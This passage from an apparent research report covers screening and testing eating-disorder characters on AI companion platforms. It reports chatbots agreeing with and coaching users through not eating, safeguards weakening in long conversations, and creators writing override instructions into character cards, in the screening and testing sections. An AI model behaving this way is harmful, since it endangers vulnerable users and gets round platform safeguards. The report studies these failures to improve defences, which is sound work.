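Researchers often report the effect of harmful content as Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation (how much individuals vary). By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is moderate and 0.8 is large.

The largest effect sizes come from research on websites. *A Meta-Analysis Examining the Influence of Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Body Image* (Rodgers, Lowy and colleagues, 2016) combined nine studies and linked exposure to body dissatisfaction (*d* = 0.41), dieting (0.68) and negative mood (1.00). It found no reliable effect on bulimic symptoms. The large effect on mood rests on only three studies.

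Newer experiments find smaller effects. Blackburn and Hogg (2024), in *#ForYou?*, randomly assigned 273 women aged 18 to 28 to watch seven or eight minutes of either pro-anorexia or neutral TikTok videos. On a nine-point scale, satisfaction with their bodies fell by 0.44 points in the pro-anorexia group and 0.17 in the neutral group. The 0.27-point difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation. Two-thirds of the 838 women who agreed to take part did not finish. Most quit during questions about their appearance and eating, before any video played, so the comparison between groups is probably still valid, but the sample may be missing the women most easily upset by the subject.

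Schönhals, Lalk and Vocks (2026), in *Fitspiration, Thinspiration, Body Positivity, and Body Neutrality Contents on Image‐Based Social Media*, studied 143 women, 62 of whom reported having anorexia or bulimia. For a week, participants filled in a questionnaire on their phones after using social media. The analysis compared each woman with herself at other times, so stable differences between people can't explain the results. After seeing thinspiration, women were sadder (*d* = 0.32), more dissatisfied with their bodies (0.26) and lower in self-esteem (0.15). The drop in self-esteem was larger among those with an eating disorder. Thinspiration had no detectable link with restrained eating that day. The study was observational, so a bad mood may sometimes have led women to look for thinspiration.

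That kind of reverse causation is a problem in this field because illness can lead people to content that then makes them feel worse. *Tick‐Tock, the Time Has Come*, a review of TikTok research, covers 22 experimental and quasi-experimental studies, but only two articles tested eating-disorder symptoms. Both found that eating-related videos worsened symptoms, which ranged from preoccupation with weight to urges to vomit. One also checked participants nine weeks later and found that those with more disordered eating at the start went on to engage more with restrictive content.

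There is decent evidence that brief exposure makes many women feel somewhat worse about their bodies, weaker evidence that it changes how they eat, and very little evidence on whether it causes eating disorders. Averages may also understate the danger to people who seek out a coach. *Risk factors for eating disorders*, a broader review, cites a meta-analysis in which idealised images had a small, statistically non-significant effect overall and a larger effect on people already at high risk.

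### What is known about chatbots

Most chatbot studies rate the chatbots' replies without tracking their effects on users. In *Food Noise & False Safety* (Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues, 2026), a co-author who is an eating-disorder clinician rated 268 replies from three small open models from 2024. She marked as unsafe up to about 30 percent of replies to neutral requests and 68.2 percent of replies in risky contexts, such as when a user disclosed an eating disorder.

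Newer models still give high-risk replies. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer for Whom?*, gave three recent open models 97 real questions from an eating-disorder forum, with and without a short invented profile of the user. The models refused outright in only 0.04 percent of cases. High-risk replies were about twice as common without a profile. Profiles that mentioned an eating disorder raised safety scores by 10 to 14 points out of 100. Replies scored 15 to 25 points safer when the profile gave a low body mass index than when it gave a high one, although people of any size can have an eating disorder.

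These were general assistants with no persona. A character whose card tells it to be cruel about food would presumably do worse, but neither team tested one.

Two studies did follow people as they used chatbots built to help them. In a ten-day pilot, 26 adults with eating disorders used a support bot called WellnessBot. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* reports that their symptoms fell over time, while Psychiatric Times' *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025) stresses that none of them questioned the bot's mistakes. These findings are compatible, but the pilot had no comparison group, so the improvement may have had nothing to do with the bot. The same review describes a trial of Therabot, a mental health chatbot, in adults who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. Over eight weeks, weight concerns fell more among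 its users than among people on a waiting list.

So a purpose-built bot may help, but that is only a weak reason not to delete every supportive persona, because persona creators usually haven't tested theirs. Even careful projects can fail. Winecoff and Klyman recount that Tessa, the National Eating Disorders Association's support chatbot, started giving weight-loss advice after its technology supplier replaced approved, prewritten answers with generated ones.

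### Peer support and fiction against contagion

People who want fewer removals can point to the losses that Feuston's participants described. They can also argue that nobody has shown fiction about eating disorders to be harmful in the way thinspiration is. The experiments above tested material that promotes thinness as a goal, which a story about a frightened patient doesn't do. Some creators are probably ill themselves and writing from experience.

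Randomised evidence supports those who want more removals, and it shows cause better than interviews do. Eating disorders also carry a raised risk of death, so a small average effect across millions of users could still do serious damage. The case for minors is harder to prove because Blackburn and Hogg, and Schönhals and colleagues, studied only adults. *Psychological Impact of Pro-Anorexia and Pro-Eating Disorder Websites on Adolescent Females*, a systematic review, found that the sites mostly influenced teenage girls negatively but also gave them a sense of support. Clinicians in Winecoff and Klyman's interviews warned that even casual dieting can quickly turn into extreme restriction in children. Their warning is expert judgment, but it is a good reason for caution where a tick-box is the only age check.

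Much of this disagreement arises because the two sides are discussing different material. Feuston's participants mourned the loss of diaries, friends and practical advice, none of which resembles a coach that shames people for eating. A rule that bans directing or romanticising disordered eating, but allows depiction and support, gives each side most of what its evidence supports.

The real conflict between them is over harm reduction. Wang and colleagues' grading scheme gives the worst rating to any usable guidance that sustains disordered eating, whatever its intention. A strict reviewer could apply that to the advice Christy valued. McAweeney, who was also one of Winecoff and Klyman's experts, warned that removing everything would also remove "really important harm reduction content". It is probably sensible to allow advice that only limits injury and to ban anything that makes the behaviour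 easier to continue or hide. Reviewers will need a clinician's help to tell the two apart.

### A labelling guide

Asking "does this glorify eating disorders?" invites a gut reaction. Four narrower questions should be easier to answer consistently.

- **Function.** What is the character for: coaching, companionship, a story or support?
- **Target.** Whose eating is at stake: the user's, the character's own or somebody else's?
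- **Instruction.** Does the card set the character up to make the target restrict, purge, hide symptoms or avoid treatment, or to reward them for it?
- **Stance.** Does the card present disordered eating with approval, with disapproval or with neither?

A character breaks the rule if it instructs the user, whatever its function or stance, or if its stance is approving, whoever the target is. All other characters stay. A character's function doesn't determine the decision, because a coach can be presented as a friend, but it helps the next reviewer know what to look for.

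Two of Wang and colleagues' grading principles carry over well. Their graders judged the likely effect on a vulnerable user rather than the tone or stated intention, and they gave no credit for disclaimers attached to harmful advice.

The table applies the guide to four invented cards.

| Invented card | Function | Target | Instruction | Stance | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maren demands a report after every meal and shames the user for eating | Coaching | User | Yes | Approving | Breaks the rule: directs |
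| Odile, a dancer, believes her illness makes her pure and lovable | Story | Herself | No | Approving | Breaks the rule: romanticises |
| Tomas, in hospital with anorexia, lies to his sister and is scared | Story | Himself | No | Neither | Allowed: depicts |
| Wren keeps the user company at dinner and urges them to trust her instead of doctors | Support | User | Yes, to avoid treatment | Disapproving | Breaks the rule: the hard case |

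Without the part about doctors, Wren is ordinary recovery support and stays up. Maren is the worst of the four, but her card may not name any disorder, so a keyword search could miss her and flag Tomas, who doesn't break the rules.

Reviewers will disagree most about Odile. A novelist might give a sick character the same beliefs and expect readers to see through them. The test is whether anything else on the card contradicts her view, such as a worried friend or a failing body. If nothing does, the card only glamorizes her beliefs.

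Role-play makes it harder to tell who a character is targeting. A controlling boyfriend in a novel gives orders to another character, but on these platforms the user plays that character, so the orders are addressed to "you". Reviewers should count the user as the target, even though this will remove some stories about abusive relationships that adults could handle.

Reviewers should also ignore the body size of the user a character is meant to coach. The models that Wang and colleagues tested were less careful with heavier users, and a reviewer could easily make the same mistake, taking a cruel coach for a fitness trainer because its intended user is fat.

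Finally, "can't tell" has to be an acceptable answer. Many cards contain little more than a name and a greeting, and a guess recorded as a firm label does more damage later than a missing label.

### Checking that reviewers agree

Before anyone relies on the labels, two reviewers should independently label the same sample of cards. Their raw agreement rate will be misleadingly high when most cards are harmless, because two people who allow nearly everything will agree nearly all the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then dividing the result by one minus the agreement expected by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

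Here are two invented samples of 100 cards each.

| | Sample A | Sample B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both reviewers flag the card | 10 | 1 |
| Only the first flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second flags it | 5 | 5 |
| Both allow it | 80 | 89 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 74.5% | 88.7% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.11 |

In sample A, each reviewer flags 15 cards. If they did so at random, both would flag the same card 2.25 percent of the time (0.15 × 0.15) and both would allow it 72.25 percent of the time (0.85 × 0.85), for a total of 74.5 percent. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.745) ÷ (1 − 0.745), or 0.61, which people usually call substantial agreement. In sample B, the reviewers agree just as often but share only one flagged card, and kappa drops almost to zero.

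Wang and colleagues compared one clinician's ratings with an AI grader's using weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Overall agreement was 0.77. It was highest, at 0.82, for replies that reinforced negative self-beliefs. It fell to 0.62 for help with hiding symptoms and 0.54 for stereotyped views of eating disorders, where the problem is often implied. When the two differed, the AI grader was usually more lenient. Because the study used only one clinician, it can't show how well two clinicians would agree. On character cards, agreement will probably be lowest on stance, because approval is also often only implied.

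Low agreement between reviewers causes problems for any classifier trained on their labels. If a classifier learned to copy the first reviewer perfectly and the company tested it against the second reviewer's labels, it would catch 10 of the 15 cards the second reviewer flagged in sample A, a recall of 67 percent. In sample B, it would catch one of six, or 17 percent. Engineers might spend months trying to improve the classifier when the low recall came from disagreement between the reviewers.

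The opposite mistake, removing harmless characters, is harder to notice. If a reviewer who flags every mention of anorexia labels both the training and the test character cards, the classifier will score well even though it removes characters about recovery. Adding more data labeled the same way reinforces this error, though it can average out careless ones.

Calculating kappa separately for each of the four questions shows where reviewers disagree. If they agree on target and instruction but not on stance, the company can rewrite the definition of stance, add worked examples like Odile, and try again on fresh cards. Careful reviewers will still disagree on some cards. Those should keep a "disputed" label and go to a human reviewer, because forcing them into one category would train the classifier to be certain about cases on which reviewers disagreed.

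## Screening a character before it is published

When a creator presses "publish", the platform can check the card before anyone else talks to the character. Software can clean up the text, read all the fields together, read the image and compare the whole card with the written rule. A person then reviews the cards that the software can't settle. The platform has to repeat this whenever the creator edits the card, or users may meet a version that nobody checked. Unlisted characters need the same check as public ones because communities share them by link.

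Many cards contain little text to screen. Only 33 percent of the roughly 3 million characters that Lee and Joseph collected had long descriptions and 4 percent had definitions, so the greeting is probably the longest text on most cards. They analysed 2.1 million English greetings, excluding those of 50 letters or fewer because most were little more than a hello. About a sixth of the analysed greetings were longer than 500 letters. The true share is probably somewhat higher, since a bug made the crawler lose about 194,000 characters with very long greetings.

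A platform can also read the definitions that creators hide, but screening can catch a character only if its creator wrote the harm down. If the whole card, hidden parts included, is a first name and "Hey, how are you?", no classifier can tell from it whether the character is a starvation coach.

### Cleaning the text and joining the fields

The first step, normalisation, makes a second copy of the text with the disguises removed. It replaces digits and look-alike symbols with the letters they stand for, and deletes invisible characters and stray spaces. The classifier should get both copies, since the disguise is a clue. A match in the clean copy shouldn't be enough to block a character, because many of the shorthand terms are also people's names.

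The software should identify a card's language before cleaning its text. A rule that turns Cyrillic look-alikes into Latin letters would expose a disguised English word but garble an ordinary Russian card. English accounted for 83 percent of the characters in Lee and Joseph's crawl, and Russian, Spanish and Portuguese were the only other languages above 1 percent.

The next step is to give the classifier every field at once. Suppose a character has the tagline "Strict, but only because she cares" and the greeting "Did you keep your promise today?" Both lines could belong to a study partner. But in the hidden definition, the user has promised not to eat, and the character is proud when they keep that promise. A classifier that read only the greeting would have no basis for flagging the character.

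The software should score the joined fields as one text rather than average a separate score for each field. In an average, three harmless fields could offset a harmful definition, even though the model that plays the character would still read that definition. The classifier also has to process the whole text, because harmful content could appear after the first page of a long definition.

Graphika reported that some creators write instructions into a card to override the model's safeguards. A language model that screens cards could follow those instructions too. The company's prompt should therefore clearly mark the card as material to judge, and the company should send any card with text addressed to a moderator or a screening system to a human reviewer.

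### Pictures and the classifiers trained on removed posts

Before language models could apply a written rule, researchers trained classifiers on examples, and posts that had disappeared from a platform were a convenient source. In 2016 Stevie Chancellor, who led the study of respelled hashtags, and two colleagues built a classifier from 62,000 Instagram posts about eating disorders, some of which had since disappeared. It was a logistic regression, which predicted whether a post had disappeared by adding up weighted evidence from its hashtags and caption. Its predictions were correct 69 percent of the time, according to *Potential benefits and limitations of machine learning* (Fardouly, Crosby and Sukunesan, 2022). Another review, *The romanticisation of mental health problems in adolescents and its implications*, notes that tags often distinguished the removed posts. That signal would be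 weaker on a character card, which has at most five tags and may have none.

Chancellor, Kalantidis and colleagues (2017) analysed images as well as text in *Multimodal Classification of Moderated Online Pro-Eating Disorder Content*. They gathered 877,000 photo posts with eating-disorder tags from Tumblr, saved the images and downloaded them again in September 2016. Tumblr replaced the image in a removed post with a standard notice, so the second download showed that its moderators had taken down only 569 of the posts.

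The 569 real removals were too few to train on, so the researchers saved them for the test and labelled 5,960 other posts themselves. They gave a 3 to posts that promoted an eating disorder, a 2 to hard cases that stayed within the rules and a 1 to clearly acceptable posts. They trained the model on 966 of the 1,207 posts rated 3 and on about 7,600 acceptable ones, many of them fashion and fitness pictures.

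The model turned each tag into a list of 128 numbers, arranged so that tags that often appear together have similar lists. A misspelling of "anorexic" was among the closest tags to "anorexia", though nobody had labeled the two as related. An image-recognition network, already trained on ordinary photographs, produced a second list of numbers for the picture. A neural network then combined the two and estimated the probability that the post broke the rules.

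The best version caught 85 percent of the removed posts (its recall), and 52 percent of the posts it flagged were ones moderators had removed (its precision). Its F1, a single score researchers often use to combine the two, was 0.65. F1 is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. It runs from 0 to 1 and stays close to the lower of the two measures, so a detector can't get a high score by flagging everything.

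The model's accuracy, the share of all posts it sorted correctly, was 89 percent, barely better than if it had flagged nothing. The test contained 4,090 acceptable posts and 569 removed ones, so a program that flagged nothing would have been right 88 percent of the time. Fardouly and colleagues compare the 89 percent with the 69 percent from Instagram and ask whether more complex data or models explain the difference. Those two figures can't show whether they do, because accuracy depends heavily on the proportion of harmful posts in a test.

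The reported scores also imply that the detector wrongly flagged about 450 of the 4,090 acceptable posts, a false positive rate of about 11 percent. Most of the acceptable posts came from tags about eating disorders, fitness or appearance, so the rate on Tumblr as a whole would probably have been lower.

In validation, a simpler type of model scored 8 to 20 points higher on the paper's summary measure when given both tags and images than when given only one of them. But Chancellor and colleagues describe two mistakes. The model gave a 99 percent probability of a violation to a black-and-white photograph of the midsection of someone who looked a healthy weight. Most of the rule-breaking pictures in the data were black and white, so it may have learned to flag the style rather than the message. It also passed a colour photograph with a slogan encouraging starvation printed across the bottom,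 because it couldn't read words inside an image.

An image step for characters should therefore transcribe any text in the picture, describe what the picture shows, and add both to the rest of the card. Moderators shouldn't base much of a decision on the picture alone. Chancellor's team points out that the same photograph of a model could appear on a fitness blog or a pro-eating-disorder one, and a picture of a thin anime heroine is just as ambiguous. Pictures matter more when the text reveals little, as with the Luigi Mangione characters that Graphika found, whose misspelled names made sense only beside his face.

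Removed posts are also flawed as training data because they reflect what moderators happened to notice. Chancellor's team suspected that people who sought out this material rarely reported it, and that outsiders rarely came across it. A classifier trained on removals would therefore learn to detect the posts that were already easiest to find.

### Comparing the card with the written rule

A classifier learns the rule from labelled examples, so when a company changes its rule, it must relabel the examples and retrain the classifier. A language model can take the rule as text. Its prompt would contain the definitions, the four questions from the labelling guide (function, target, instruction and stance), a few worked examples such as Maren and Tomas, and then the card.

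The model should answer each question separately and quote the words on the card that support its answer. An ordinary program can then fail any card that instructs the user or approves of the illness. Reviewers can check the quotes, and if the model labels a card as approving but can't quote anything approving, the label is probably a guess. If reviewers later rewrite the definition of stance, the company can edit the prompt and rerun its test cards the same day.

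The closest evidence on how well this works comes from related tasks. Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label characters by traits such as occupation, personality and relationship to the user. Each prompt contained the task, a fixed list of categories, and the character's name, tags, description and opening scene. On a sample of 1,000 characters, Gemini's labels matched the majority vote of three models 91.2 percent of the time. The researchers checked 100 characters by hand and agreed with the labels in 96 percent of cases.

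Both figures are a little inflated because Gemini was one of the three voters and the researchers seem to have checked finished labels without first making their own. An occupation is also much easier to identify from a card than approval of an illness. Still, the result shows that a fairly cheap model could consistently label messy cards from many platforms.

Wei and colleagues also tested three models built to detect unsafe text. They labelled 500 pairs of questions and chatbot replies by hand and compared the models' labels with their own.

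| Model | Recall | Precision | F1 | False positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MD-Judge | 88% | 85% | 0.87 | about 19% |
| Qwen3Guard | 95% | 82% | 0.88 | about 26% |
| WildGuard | 72% | 79% | 0.75 | about 24% |

The last column can be calculated from the others, which are consistent with a sample of about 275 unsafe replies and 225 safe ones. These were replies to deliberately provocative questions, and the average character card is far easier to clear, so a platform should not expect to hold back a fifth of its harmless characters, which would be unworkable. The models in the table date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. They also screened for general kinds of harm, whereas a platform would be applying its own rule about eating disorders.

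The AI grader in Wang and colleagues' study, described earlier, is more relevant here, but it was weakest at detecting harm that a reply only implied. A similar model reading character cards would probably catch Maren, who gives orders, more reliably than Odile, who only makes her illness sound beautiful. Before relying on any model, a company should test it on cards that its own reviewers have labelled, including many like Odile's.

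### Predicting trouble from a character's traits

A platform could also examine which kinds of character tend to produce harmful content. Wei and colleagues had Gemini label characters' traits for this purpose, in what they call the first large-scale safety study of character platforms. They selected 100 popular characters and 100 random ones from each of 16 platforms, including all five in Graphika's report, for a total of 3,200.

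Their 5,000 questions came from SALAD-Bench, a public collection of harmful requests in 16 categories such as fraud, privacy and toxic content. The researchers asked each character 50 of these questions, each in a new chat, so each platform's characters together went through the full set twice. MD-Judge, the first model in the table above, rated the replies from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted any reply rated 3 or higher as unsafe.

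On average, 65.1 percent of the platforms' replies were unsafe. Rates ranged from just under 39 percent on LoveScape to about 80 percent on Joyland, and Character.AI had the third-lowest rate. Ten general-purpose models without personas, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 17.7 percent on the same questions.

The 65.1 percent doesn't describe ordinary chats, because the researchers chose the benchmark's harder questions and few users ask for fraud schemes. Some of the unsafe replies may also come from villains speaking in character, and the researchers say that fiction needs such characters. Still, these factors don't easily explain the gap between the platforms and general models. The measured gap may even be too small, since MD-Judge's false alarms could account for much of the general models' 17.7 percent.

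Unsafe rates also varied among characters on the same platform. Wei and colleagues compared each character's rate with its platform's average, and the table shows the average difference for characters with each trait.

| Feature | Less safe than the platform's average | Safer than the platform's average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Occupation | Villain, criminal, sex worker (more than 15 points) | Doctor, teacher, police officer |
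| Personality | Cruel, vain, corrupt (about 13 points) | Humble, optimistic, diplomatic (about 10 points) |
| Relationship to the user | Enemy (8 points), paramour (7) | Acquaintance (5 points), friend (4) |
| Feelings about the user | Dislikes them (5 points) | Likes them (2 points) |
| Appearance | Overweight (5 points) | Weak (8 points) |
| Past suffering | Not a victim (1.5 points) | Victim (3 points) |

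Popular characters were less safe than random ones on 13 of the 16 platforms, and the difference was statistically significant on eight. Race had almost no effect on safety.

The team then trained models to predict from these features whether a character was among the less safe. The best of six methods, gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees, reached an F1 of 0.81, a good score for a model that takes no conversations as input. There are several reasons to doubt that the model would do as well on eating-disorder characters on the day they are published.

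For the prediction task, the researchers called a character "unsafer" if its unsafe rate was at least one standard deviation above the mean, and "safer" if it was below the mean. They dropped everyone in between from both training and testing, arguing that either label would be acceptable there and that counting these characters would inflate the results. Counting them would inflate the results if either label were scored as correct, but dropping these borderline characters also makes the task easier. If the rates followed a bell curve, about a third of the characters fell in that gap, and a moderator would have to decide about them too.

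The labels are noisy because each rests on 50 questions. A character that would give unsafe replies to 65 percent of all such questions could easily score 58 or 72 percent on its 50 by chance. Some characters near the cut-offs must have been mislabeled.

None of the study's 16 categories is named for eating disorders, and a character that refuses to explain fraud could still congratulate a user for not eating. Questions about eating disorders might fall under "dissemination of dangerous information", but the study doesn't report them separately, and the best F1 for predicting that category was only 0.63.

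Screening by these traits may also rank characters wrongly. The previous section's rule forbids both Graphika's harsh coach and its admiring companion. The coach is cruel and contemptuous of the user, so it fits the less safe column well. But the companion is a friend who likes the user and is visibly ill, so it would probably fall in the safer column on almost every row. "Overweight" was also one of the six most important features in the overall model. On a platform worried about eating disorders, that would make a fat character who is content with her body look riskier than a frail one who praises the user for losing weight.

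Popularity was another of the six, and a new character doesn't have any.

Cruelty and control are also common in role-play. Two students who read samples of 300 greetings each for Lee and Joseph judged the user to be less powerful than the other characters in 43 percent of cases and more powerful in 17 percent. A detector that treated domination as a warning sign would flag much of the platform's romantic role-play. For these reasons, a trait score is better used to choose which characters to test first in conversation than to decide which to block.

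### Why rare characters cause so many false alarms

Even a very good detector will be wrong about most of the characters it flags if violations are rare enough. As an illustration, suppose a platform gets 300,000 new characters a day, based on Character.AI telling Futurism that users created hundreds of thousands daily. Suppose too that 0.1 percent, or 300, break the eating-disorder rule (nobody knows the real share) and that the detector catches 90 percent of those. The table compares two false positive rates.

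| Per day | 1% false positive rate | 0.1% false positive rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful characters caught | 270 | 270 |
| Harmful characters missed | 30 | 30 |
| Harmless characters flagged | 2,997 | 300 |
| All characters flagged | 3,267 | 570 |
| Precision | 8% | 47% |
| F1 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

The detector wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless characters, but 11 of every 12 characters it flags are harmless. This is because there are 999 harmless characters for each harmful one, so even 1 percent of them outnumber the harmful characters it catches, which are nearly all of the harmful ones.

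In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cards, the same detector would have a precision of 99 percent and an F1 of 0.94, compared with an F1 of 0.15 on the live platform. An F1 score therefore means little unless the test has about the same share of harmful cards as the platform, or the developer also reports the false positive rate.

If the Tumblr classifier's error rates held for character cards, it would flag nearly 33,000 characters a day, and fewer than 1 percent of them would be harmful. Even a better detector loses precision when harmful characters are rarer. With 30 harmful characters a day instead of 300, precision would drop back to about 8 percent even at the 0.1 percent false positive rate.

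One way to flag only 0.1 percent of harmless cards is to use two models in a row. Suppose the first is cheap to run, catches 95 percent of harmful cards and flags 5 percent of harmless ones. It passes the cards it flags, about 15,300, to a slower, more careful model, which flags 95 percent of the harmful cards it receives and 2 percent of the harmless ones. Together they catch just over 90 percent of harmful cards and flag 0.1 percent of harmless ones, as in the right-hand column of the table. The second model costs more to run but has to process only about one card in 20.

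This works this well only if the two models make unrelated mistakes. Both will probably misjudge some of the same cards, such as stories in which someone comforts a user who is ill. Lee and Joseph found a cluster of at least 250 greetings in which another character catches the user self-harming and comforts them. The cheap model would flag similar stories about eating disorders because of their subject, and the careful model might not clear them as often as it clears pirates and pop stars.

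A company also needs to test a detector on many harmless cards to know whether its false alarm rate is as low as 0.1 percent. A detector with that rate would usually make no mistakes on 500 harmless cards, but a detector with twice that rate would often make none either. As a rule of thumb, a detector has to get through about 3,000 harmless cards without a false alarm before a company can be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.1 percent. Those cards should be a random sample from the platform, since a set of hard cases would make the rate look worse than it is.

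### Which cards people should read

The false positive rate largely determines how many reviewers a company must hire. Suppose a reviewer needs two minutes to read a flagged card and can do this for six hours a day, or 180 cards. The 3,267 flags in the left-hand column would keep 18 reviewers busy every day, and the 570 in the right-hand column would need just over three. Because creators also publish at weekends and reviewers work five days a week, the company would have to employ about 25 people in the first case and about 4.5 in the second.

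Reviewers would spend about 24 minutes reading for every harmful character they found at the higher rate, and about four minutes at the lower one. Having a second reader check every card would double all of these figures. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they correctly recognised 90 percent of the harmful cards in the queue, the whole pipeline would catch 81 percent of the harmful characters.

Chancellor and colleagues suggest choosing the cut-off according to what happens after a flag. If a person checks every flag, the company can favour recall and accept more false alarms. If software acts alone, precision matters more, because nobody will notice if it blocks a recovery companion. They also warn that such a system gives moderators more material to review, some of it distressing.

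If two models, or two runs of the same model, answer the question about stance differently, a person should read the card. Such disagreement is probably a better signal than a model's confidence, since the healthy-looking person on Tumblr got a 99 percent probability of a violation. People should also read any card that offers support while discouraging treatment, because the difference between the hard case and an ordinary complaint about a bad doctor may be one sentence.

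Some cards have too little text for the model to judge. If it returned "can't tell" on just 1 percent of new characters, reviewers would get 3,000 more cards a day, nearly doubling their workload at the higher false positive rate. Reviewers can't judge a character from a first name and a greeting either, so the company gains nothing by sending them those cards. It would learn more by having software chat with the characters.

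Finally, someone has to look for the harmful characters that the detector missed. In the example, there are 30 a day among almost 297,000 unflagged cards. Reading 1,000 of those cards at random every day would take more than five people, and they would find about one harmful character every ten days. It makes more sense to draw most of the sample from unflagged cards that mention food, weight or bodies. Reviewers can also mix in test cards they have written, so that the company knows how many of those there were to find.

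## Testing and monitoring what a character says

Before publishing a character, a platform can have software chat with it and check the replies. After publication, the platform can monitor users' conversations with the character.

### Why a card and its replies can differ

An innocuous card can produce a harmful character because the model writes most of the dialogue, and companion chatbots tend to agree with the user. In *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026), 90.9 percent of replies from Replika, a popular companion app, supported the user or echoed what they had said. This agreement is pleasant after a bad day at work, but when a user announces a plan not to eat, it leads an ordinary boyfriend character to coach them through it, even if his card never mentions food.

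A disturbing card can also produce a harmless character. A model with strong safety training might refuse to play Maren, the invented coach from the labelling guide, and urge the user to eat. Nobody seems to have tested starvation-coach cards on several models. In the closest experiment, described below, ten models played the same characters, and the worst failed about ten times as often as the best.

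A good test result shouldn't prevent the removal of Maren's card, though. The card breaks the written rule, and the company could switch to a model with weaker safeguards next month. Tests are most useful for cards that reviewers can't judge by reading alone.

### CompanionSafe and the effect of longer conversations

In their 16-platform benchmark, Wei and colleagues asked each question in a new chat, so they couldn't measure how characters change during a conversation. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simulated users.

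The researchers started from 13 kinds of harm, such as manipulation, verbal abuse and self-harm, and used a language model to split them into 135 specific behaviours. For each kind of harm they created 100 simulated users, who varied in traits such as age (from schoolchildren to older adults), mood and current risk of self-harm. Another model wrote a companion character to suit each user, along with a short situation that might provoke the harmful behaviour. This produced 1,300 settings.

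Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash played the users and was instructed to press for the behaviour being tested. The model playing the character was given only the character's card and the conversation, so its instructions didn't reveal the test. Claude Sonnet 5 then judged each conversation, marking it unsafe if the character showed the target behaviour and citing the replies that showed it. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations for all ten models and for the two with the lowest and highest overall rates.

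| Turns in the conversation | Average of ten models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen3-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9.8% | 1.2% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 19.7% | 3.5% | 40.5% |
| 5 | 25.1% | 5.1% | 51.3% |
| 7 | 28.1% | 5.4% | 57.9% |

Of the seven-turn conversations that went wrong, 16 percent did so in the first reply and 44 percent after the third. A test that stops after one reply would miss most of these failures.

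The researchers generated new conversations for each length, so each row covers a different set of chats. Judging from the figures, about 4.6 percent of all seven-turn conversations failed at the first reply, roughly half the failure rate of the one-turn conversations. Presumably the simulated user pushed harder when it had only one message.

To choose a judge, Liao and colleagues had people label 390 conversations and compared three models' labels with the human ones. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with people almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.95. GPT-4o had a kappa of 0.78 overall but only 0.11 on conversations in which Gemini 3.8 Flash played the character, fewer than 5 percent of which people had marked as unsafe. A judge can therefore look reliable on average and still be poor at finding the rare failures of a fairly safe model.

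The choice of simulated user mattered even more. On a smaller set of the same settings, the unsafe rate ranged from 5 percent when GPT-4o mini played the user to 19 percent when Gemini 3.8 Flash did. The researchers used the toughest simulator for their main results, so the table shows how models behave under pressure and probably overstates how often ordinary chats go wrong. Because the rate depends so much on the simulator, two platforms can't compare their failure rates unless they use the same one.

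None of the 13 categories is specifically about eating disorders. The self-harm category covers intentional damage to a person's physical well-being, which could include starvation, but the study gives no separate rate for it.

### Simulated users with eating disorders on Replika and Character.AI

The "personas" in Juneja and Lomidze's title are simulated users. They made nine, covering depression, anxiety, post-traumatic stress, eating disorders (two of the nine) and incel beliefs, a misogynistic online ideology. Language models drafted the descriptions, and a clinical psychologist picked the most suitable. To check that each description produced the expected symptoms, they had the simulator fill in standard psychological questionnaires in character.

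Gemini 2.5 Flash simulated the users, partly because it kept role-playing on sensitive subjects when other models refused. Software scored how well each line fitted the user's description and the scenario, and sent about a quarter of the lines back for rewriting. Each simulated user first made small talk with Replika for 40 exchanges, then went through nine scenarios of up to 15 turns, four written for its condition and five that all users shared. GPT-5 labelled each of Replika's 1,674 replies as harmful or not.

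Including small talk, the harmful share was 15.2 percent overall and 26.6 percent for the users with eating disorders, the highest of the five groups. In the four eating-disorder scenarios, which covered secrecy, feeling judged, pledges not to eat and making up for having eaten, it ranged from 44 to 63 percent. In one exchange, a user who felt guilty about eating asked for support in not eating the next day, and Replika promised to give it.

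These scenario rates all match whole numbers of replies out of 32, so each seems to rest on just two conversations, one for each simulated user. Another pair of conversations might have given quite different percentages.

The researchers then repeated the test on Character.AI and labelled 35.7 percent of 1,586 replies harmful. They chose two widely used neutral characters, "Boyfriend" and "Arranged Girlfriend", over ones with names like "Toxic Girlfriend", which could have inflated the result. Two characters can't represent a catalogue of 18 million, and the 35.7 percent combines all five groups of users. But the result does show that ordinary romance characters can respond badly to people in trouble even without a malicious creator.

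The 35.7 percent figure is not comparable with the 28.1 percent in *CompanionSafe*, because the first is a share of replies and the second is a share of whole conversations, which fail if even one reply is bad.

The quoted examples leave little doubt that harmful replies occurred, but the exact rates are uncertain because they depend on GPT-5's scoring. GPT-5's harm labels matched human labels on 86.8 percent of 250 exchanges from the Replika study, but if that sample was typical, labeling every exchange harmless would have matched about 85 percent. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would have been a better measure. GPT-5 may also be more or less accurate on Character.AI exchanges, which differ in style.

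### Safeguards that weakened after dozens of messages

A test of even 15 turns may be too short. *No license required* (Hengesbach and Winters, 2026), a report for the Consumer Federation of America and the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes tests of five of Character.AI's most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters. One researcher had one conversation of roughly 100 to 200 messages with each character, posing as an adult who took antidepressants and was unhappy with them.

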